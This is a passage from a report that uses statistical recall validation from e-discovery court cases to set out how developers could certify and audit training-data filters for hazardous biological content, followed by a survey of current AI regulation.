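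Requiring end-to-end recall was more useful than choosing between the two margins. The usual formula applies a margin to whatever proportion the sample measures, so in a null set a two-point margin applies to elusion, not recall. The protocol in *Rio Tinto* allows parties to assume a rate of 50% when they don't know the true one, which gives the familiar sample of about 2,400. In the table below, a review has found 5,000 relevant documents and left a million unread, and the sample of unread documents contains no relevant ones. The last two columns use 95% confidence and treat the 5,000 as known exactly.

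| Confidence and margin | Documents to sample | Relevant documents that could remain | Recall that the sample supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, five points | 385 | 7,750 | 39% |
| 95%, two points | 2,400 | 1,250 | 80% |
| 98%, two points | 3,380 | 890 | 85% |

The plaintiffs' sample, almost nine times as large as OpenAI's, would have made a real difference in a case like this. But if the review had found only 500 relevant documents, even the largest sample would support a recall of just 36%. So a court that orders a confidence level and a margin for the null set has not decided how well the party must demonstrate its recall.

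### When someone doubts a passed test

In the patent dispute *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, Deal Genius searched five people's email with keywords and produced 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. Favro notes that parties sometimes agree to stop searching if elusion is below a benchmark such as 2%, so this result appeared excellent.

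O2COOL then asked for one more search, which combined the subject of the patent with two people's surnames. It returned 28 documents, none of which had been in the sample, and Deal Genius conceded that all of them were relevant. O2COOL then proposed a slightly broader search, which returned 50 documents, including attachments and related messages, but Deal Genius refused to read them.

Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the 50 documents because the burden was trivial and the documents might show whether Deal Genius had knowingly infringed the patent. He also doubted the elusion test because the null set contained a great many emails from outside the relevant period, which he thought had made the sample less likely to include relevant documents.

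But a random sample of 2,397 documents out of 590,706 has an 89% chance of containing none of a particular 28, so their absence is no sign that anything went wrong. The result was also worse than it looked. By the time of the order, the null set had grown to 662,502 documents, and Favro calculated that about 530 of them were relevant. The 95% interval runs from about 70 to 2,000.

The 530 missed documents have to be compared with the number Deal Genius had found. If it had found only the 54, its recall was about 9%. It had also handed over more than 2,000 documents earlier in the dispute, and if all of those were relevant, its recall was nearer 80%. The elusion rate is the same in both cases. Deal Genius could have missed more than 13,000 documents and still met the 2% benchmark.

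A party can also run a test properly and report it wrongly. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, United Airlines told the plaintiffs that its TAR process had a recall of 85% and a precision of 58%. The correct figures were about 97% and 17%. United had produced some 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were relevant, and in 2018 the court gave the plaintiffs six more months to work through them. The plaintiffs discovered the error only because they received the documents and found so many irrelevant ones. An error that overstated recall would have been much harder for them to notice, since the missing documents would have stayed with United.

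Opponents usually need some evidence of a problem before a court will intervene. In 2026 a magistrate judge let a party use a generative AI tool to make the final decision on relevance for 204,444 documents, with people checking samples from each category. The other side had not challenged this design. According to ComplexDiscovery, the judge declined to order validation metrics because nobody had shown a gap in the documents the party produced. This is hard on opponents because validation metrics are one of the main ways to discover a gap.

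Judges have sometimes been more willing to let opponents inspect the labels. In the Uber case, the Federal Trade Commission also asked for a random sample of the training documents Uber had marked as not relevant. Hixson thought this request "has merit", and eDiscovery Today quotes him explaining that parties sometimes exchange training sets so each can see what the other is calling relevant.

### What carries over to training data

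The sampling designs also work well for training-data filters. A developer with a two-stage filter can follow *Broiler Chicken* and *Diisocyanates* by sampling the documents that the filter removed, those that the classifier cleared and those that the keyword list never passed on, then having an expert review them all in random order. The sample of removed documents is essential, whatever the court in Washington decided about lawsuits, because most of what a filter removes may be harmless.

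The sample sizes courts have accepted can be too small for training data filters. If a sample of 2,000 documents from O'Brien and colleagues' null set of 375 million contained no targets, as many as 560,000 targets could still remain in the set. That result would support a claim of 87% recall for a filter that had caught 3.9 million targets, but not even 2% for one that had caught 10,000.

Proportionality is a poor guide to how much recall a filter needs. Landow argued for 75% on the grounds that the alternatives were worse and cost more, and a court could accept this because the rules require only a reasonable search. In a corpus with four million targets, 75% recall would leave a million for the model to learn from. Unlike a litigant, who can't choose to give up the lawsuit's evidence, a developer who finds that every available filter has low recall can also decide to remove more harmless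 text, or not to train on that part of the corpus.

Johnston's treatment of cost is more useful. He would not accept without evidence that a sample was too expensive. A developer who makes the same claim should have to state how many labels the test requires and what they would cost.

The biggest difference is still that a filter developer has no opponent. O2COOL, Deal Genius's opponent, thought of the search that found 28 missed documents. Courts can trust a party's choice of method until someone identifies a problem, because the other side is looking for one. No one plays that role for a developer, so the developer should have to provide the evidence without being asked.

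A developer could also pay an outside team to find misses and let it propose its own searches of the null set. The team would need to see some hazardous documents, but courts handle a similar disclosure problem. Under the protocol in *Rio Tinto*, each side had to show the other even the irrelevant documents it had used for training and testing. The recipients could use them only to check the labels and had to return or destroy them afterwards.

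In a lawsuit, a missed document matters if it would change the outcome, so Peck could disregard several that repeated what was already known. Extra copies of a dangerous text do matter in a training corpus, because models learn repeated text more thoroughly. Peck's other point, that one very important document can outweigh many minor ones, applies to both. A developer who finds a working set of instructions among the documents the filter missed shouldn't accept the filter just because its recall is above the goal.

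Courts can also correct a failed search easily. Johnston and Favro ordered the parties to hand over any relevant documents found in the further checks. A developer can do the equivalent only before training, by removing the missed documents and others like them. After training, the developer has to retrain the model or try to suppress what it learned from them.

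## A worked certificate and how to check it

Suppose a developer filters a corpus of 400 million documents and wants to certify that the filter removed at least 95% of those that would help someone build a biological weapon. The filter removed 4 million documents. Before drawing any sample, the developer divides the remaining 396 million into 4 million that scored just below the threshold and 392 million with low scores. The case is invented, but a real developer would do the same calculation.

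### The calculation

Qualified people label a random sample from each group without knowing which group a document came from.

| Group | Documents | Labelled | Targets found | Estimated targets | Cautious limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4 million | 2,000 | 600 | 1,200,000 | at least 1,113,000 |
| Kept, just below the threshold | 4 million | 5,000 | 25 | 20,000 | at most 30,400 |
| Kept, low score | 392 million | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | at most 26,800 |

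The estimated recall is 1,200,000 / 1,220,000, or 98.4%. For the certificate, the developer replaces each estimate with an exact one-sided limit. All three limits have to hold at once, so the developer splits the 5% error allowance equally and gives each limit a 1.67% chance of being wrong.

1. Removed documents: if 27.83% of them were targets, a sample of 2,000 would contain 600 or more only 1.67% of the time. The filter therefore caught at least 27.83% of 4 million, or about 1,113,000.
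2. Documents just below the threshold: if 0.76% of them were targets, a sample of 5,000 would contain 25 or fewer only 1.67% of the time. The filter therefore missed at most about 30,400 here.
3. Low-scoring documents: with no targets in the sample, the limit is 1 − 0.0167^(1/60,000), or about one document in 14,650. That is at most 26,800 of the 392 million.

The lower bound on recall is then

1,113,000 / (1,113,000 + 30,400 + 26,800) = 95.1%

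and the developer can certify 95%. Using an ordinary 95% limit for each group would have given 96.0%, but the guarantee would then cover only 85% of samples, because each of the three limits could fail 5% of the time.

Now suppose the labellers find one target among the 60,000 low-scoring documents. The estimated recall barely moves, from 98.4% to 97.8%. But the limit for that group rises from 26,800 to 39,600, and the bound becomes

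1,113,000 / (1,113,000 + 30,400 + 39,600) = 94.1%

so the developer can't certify 95%. This could easily happen to a good filter. If the low-scoring group really contained 6,500 targets, true recall would be about 97.8%, yet the sample would be free of targets only 37% of the time. A developer who wanted to be able to tolerate one such find should have planned for about 84,000 low-scoring documents instead of 60,000. Labelling another 24,000 after seeing the result would be a second test, which the plan did not allow for.

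The developer can legitimately raise the certified recall by also removing the 4 million documents just below the threshold. The only remaining misses are then in the low-scoring group, and recall is at least 1,113,000 / (1,113,000 + 39,600), or 96.6%. This doesn't need a new sample, because all three limits hold at once in at least 95% of samples, whichever groups the developer decides to remove, as long as the boundaries between the groups were fixed in advance. However, it removes another 1% of the corpus, and only about one in 200 of those documents is a target.

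The developer could have certified a higher recall by spreading the same 67,000 labels evenly over the whole corpus instead of dividing them among three groups. The sample would have contained about 204 targets, of which the filter would have missed three or four, and the bound would have been about 96%. The three-group bound is lower because it adds up three separate worst cases, which loosens it more than stratification tightens it. But the three-group design gives the developer 25 examples of what the filter narrowly missed, which are useful for improving the next version.

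### Writing it out

The certificate for the first result could read:

> With 95% confidence, the filter removed at least 95% of the documents in corpus version 7 that meet target definition 3 under labelling procedure 2, and at most 57,200 such documents remain.

A reader can't judge that sentence without the following details.

| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Version 3, with its borderline examples; a general version is public and an outside assessor holds the full text |
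| Corpus | Version 7, with 400 million documents after the removal of duplicates, each counted once; a digital fingerprint of the whole list |
| Filter | Fingerprints of the code, keyword list and classifier; the threshold |
| Sampling | The boundaries between groups, the sample sizes, the random seed and its origin, and the program that turns the seed into a sample |
| Labelling | The labellers' qualifications, what they could see, how often they agreed, who settled disagreements, and any documents a language model refused to assess |
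| Results | 600 of 2,000, 25 of 5,000 and 0 of 60,000; the division of the error allowance |
| Earlier tests | None; an outside party holds the plan, which allowed one test |
| Exclusions before filtering | Unreadable files and spam, none of which went into training |

The last item must distinguish documents the developer threw away before filtering, which the model can't learn from, from documents that skipped the filter and went straight into training, which it can. Suppose the developer had trusted a collection of licensed textbooks, left it out of corpus version 7, and trained on it unfiltered. If the collection contained 60,000 targets, the lower bound on recall for everything the model trained on would be 90.5% instead of 95.1%, although every figure in the certificate would still be correct.

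The seed is the number that determines which documents a program picks. A developer who can choose it freely could try many seeds and keep one whose sample contains no targets. Suppose the low-scoring group contains 45,000 targets, which puts true recall just under 95%. A random sample of 60,000 documents from that group has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing none of them. But a developer who used a language model to preview the samples from 1,000 seeds would have a 64% chance of finding at least one sample with no targets. The developer should therefore fix the corpus and the groups first, then take the seed from a later event that nobody could have predicted, such as a public lottery draw.

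A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the hash changes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how to make one for a whole dataset. The developer hashes the documents' identifiers, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the Merkle root, remains. An auditor can recompute the root later to see whether the list has changed. For a recall certificate, the identifiers should be hashes of the text, because if they were plain serial numbers, someone could edit a document without changing the root. The developer can also prove that a document belongs to the certified corpus by showing about 29 intermediate values, without revealing the other 400 million documents.

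The developer should also give the auditor a list of all 67,000 sampled documents. The model protocol by Grossman and Cormack requires a similar table in lawsuits that lists each document's identifier, the group it came from and the expert's decision.

### Checking it from outside

An auditor could start by recalculating the bounds, which takes a few minutes and tests only the arithmetic. The auditor should also rerun the filter on some of the documents to check that it reproduces the recorded decisions, and confirm that the three groups add up to the whole corpus.

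Ideally, the auditor would draw a new sample, but it has to be large. Even if the low-scoring group contained 26,800 targets, the most the certificate allows, a new sample of 5,000 would include at least one only 29% of the time. A small spot check that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence. If the auditor can't get another 60,000 labels, it is better to control the original draw by supplying the seed and running the sampling program, and to put the remaining effort into the labels.

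The auditor should relabel documents to check for both false targets and overlooked ones. If the auditor's experts reject one in ten of the 600 targets among the removed documents, the bound falls from 95.1% to 94.6%, and the certificate fails. Relabelling 200 of the 600 would be enough to detect this error rate. Overlooked targets are harder to detect. Just one among the 60,000 low-scoring documents would make the certificate fail, and an auditor who rereads a random tenth of them has only a 10% chance of finding it. The auditor should also scan all 60,000 with several different detectors and reread every document that any of them flags.

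The auditor can also search the null set for targets that a filter is likely to miss, such as protocols in other languages or instructions split over several forum posts. Grossman and Cormack recommend such keyword searches as a supplement to random sampling, and compare them to audit sampling in accounting. They consider the searches especially useful when relevant documents are rare and someone can guess what the hard ones look like.

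Finding some misses doesn't refute the certificate, which allows for as many as 57,200, but their number and any pattern among them matter. If the search confirmed 10,000 targets in the low-scoring group, the developer would have been mildly lucky to draw a clean sample, with a chance of about 22%. If it confirmed 30,000, the chance would be 1%, and it would be more likely that the labellers overlooked some targets or that the sample wasn't random. If most of the misses were working instructions in one language, the developer should fix the filter whatever its overall recall.

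### Was this the corpus that trained the model?

The certificate is useless if the developer trained the model on data other than the filtered dataset. The auditor needs to know that the developer did not restore any removed documents or add other data before training.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud studied the closely related problem of how a developer can convince a verifier that particular data produced a model's weights. They call a protocol that does this a "Proof-of-Training-Data". One of their checks uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to text it has just trained on. A verifier with copies of the model saved at different points in training can therefore test whether the model saw a particular document. They also describe how a developer can commit to the random seed used in training, for much the same reason that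 the developer shouldn't control the seed for a recall sample.

Showing that a document was used in training is easier than showing that it wasn't. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves the second task to future research, and adds that the protocol by Choi and colleagues doesn't work when the data isn't fully known before training, as in reinforcement learning. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to provide evidence, with formal guarantees, that a document wasn't used.

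Training on undeclared data is a separate loophole. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who first trains on a private dataset and then continues on the approved one. It proposes that the developer hand over copies of the model saved throughout training, starting with the untrained version, and a record of the data used between them. The verifier repeats some of the training steps and compares the results. Repeating all of them would amount to training the model again, and companies may be reluctant to share the copies.

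Cryptography could reduce how much data the developer has to share. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later have a chosen function computed on the hidden data. In principle, they could use this to check whether the hash of any removed document appears in it. But *Training Witnesses* says that cryptographic proofs of training require a lot of computation and that some work only for tiny models.

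An auditor with access to the developer's systems can more simply compare the hashes of the files that the training run read against the certified list. This relies on the logs being genuine, so it gives less protection against a determined cheat than a proof would. It should catch honest mistakes, which may well be more common than cheating, such as an engineer loading an older, unfiltered copy of the corpus.

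### What voids a certificate

A certificate applies to one corpus, one filter and one definition, and several ordinary events can make it out of date.

The most common change is probably new data. Developers add recent web pages, buy collections and use special mixtures for the last part of training. The new documents need their own sample, even if they pass through the same filter, because the filter may do worse on them. The developer can then add the limits for the new data to the old ones, provided the error allowance covers both.

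Synthetic data is easy to overlook because nobody collected it from outside. If a language model rewrites the filtered corpus as textbooks or exercises, it may add content it learned from its own, unfiltered training data. The earlier filtering didn't cover this new text, so the developer has to filter and sample it like any other text.

Developers may also want to put back some of what they removed. In the example, about 2.8 million of the 4 million removed documents are harmless, and a second classifier could restore many of them. But if it also restored 5% of the targets, certified recall would fall from 95.1% to 90.4%. Removing more documents is safe because it can't lower recall.

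The example also counts each document once, even though training may repeat some documents. If most of the documents the filter misses are scientific papers, and the developer later trains on papers four times, the model will see a larger share of the target text than the certificate indicates.

If the developer changes the definition of harmful content, the old certificate still holds for the old definition but doesn't cover what the developer now considers dangerous. The developer can relabel the same 67,000 documents under the new definition as long as nobody used the sample to revise the filter or choose the new wording. Otherwise, the developer needs a new sample.

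Finally, the certificate is void if someone discovers that the filter skipped a batch of files or that the labellers misread the definition. The developer should say in advance who decides whether this has happened and how readers will find out.

### What regulators ask for

No law or official code appears to require developers to measure a filter's recall. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

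That chapter lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among eight examples of safety measures, and illustrates it with data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, not text about weapons. A company that filters must describe the measure to the EU's AI Office, explain why it is appropriate and state its limitations. It must also keep a detailed description for at least ten years. A filter's miss rate is surely one of its limitations, but a company could meet the requirement as worded by stating only that filters are imperfect.

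The Code sets a much higher standard for tests of the finished model than for filters. Its glossary mentions sufficiently large samples, statistical significance, blinding and agreement between annotators as signs of a sound evaluation. A recall certificate should include all of these too, so the AI Office could extend this standard to filters without inventing a new one.

The EU's standard forms require less. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has a field for methods of detecting unsuitable data sources, with a recommended length of 400 words, and another for data processing in general. Neither field requires an error rate. But the Code's *Transparency Chapter* requires companies to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years, which would help an auditor trace changes to a filter.

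The public summary of training data is no stricter. Developers fill in its field on illegal content with a few general phrases. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the AI Office can fine companies that fail to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office will not check whether a company used specific content for training. The notice sensibly requires a company that trains a model further to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

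*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets. This disclosure may indicate that a filter exists, but not how well it works. California's SB 53 goes further on safety. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties. The developers choose the measures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends this approach as a way to generate evidence for later rules while AI is changing quickly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law sets no minimum for what companies promise and doesn't require independent verification. For filters, the objection seems right, because a developer can comply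 by stating that it filters its data without providing any evidence about recall.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026 (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*), requires large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits of their safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An auditor could presumably test a recall figure if a company had already published one, but that gives companies little reason to publish one. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version of the bill has no such provision, and the bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent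 AI evals*).

Several proposals from late 2026 would put assessors inside AI companies or give outside assessors more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, argues that assessors who work inside a company can examine risks that depend on its internal systems and practices.

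Assessors of this kind could solve the main practical problems with checking a certificate. They could read hazardous documents without anyone publishing them, draw the sample themselves and watch which files the training run loads. But the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would test models after training and before deployment. They would have to arrive before training starts to check a filter while the developer can still fix it cheaply.
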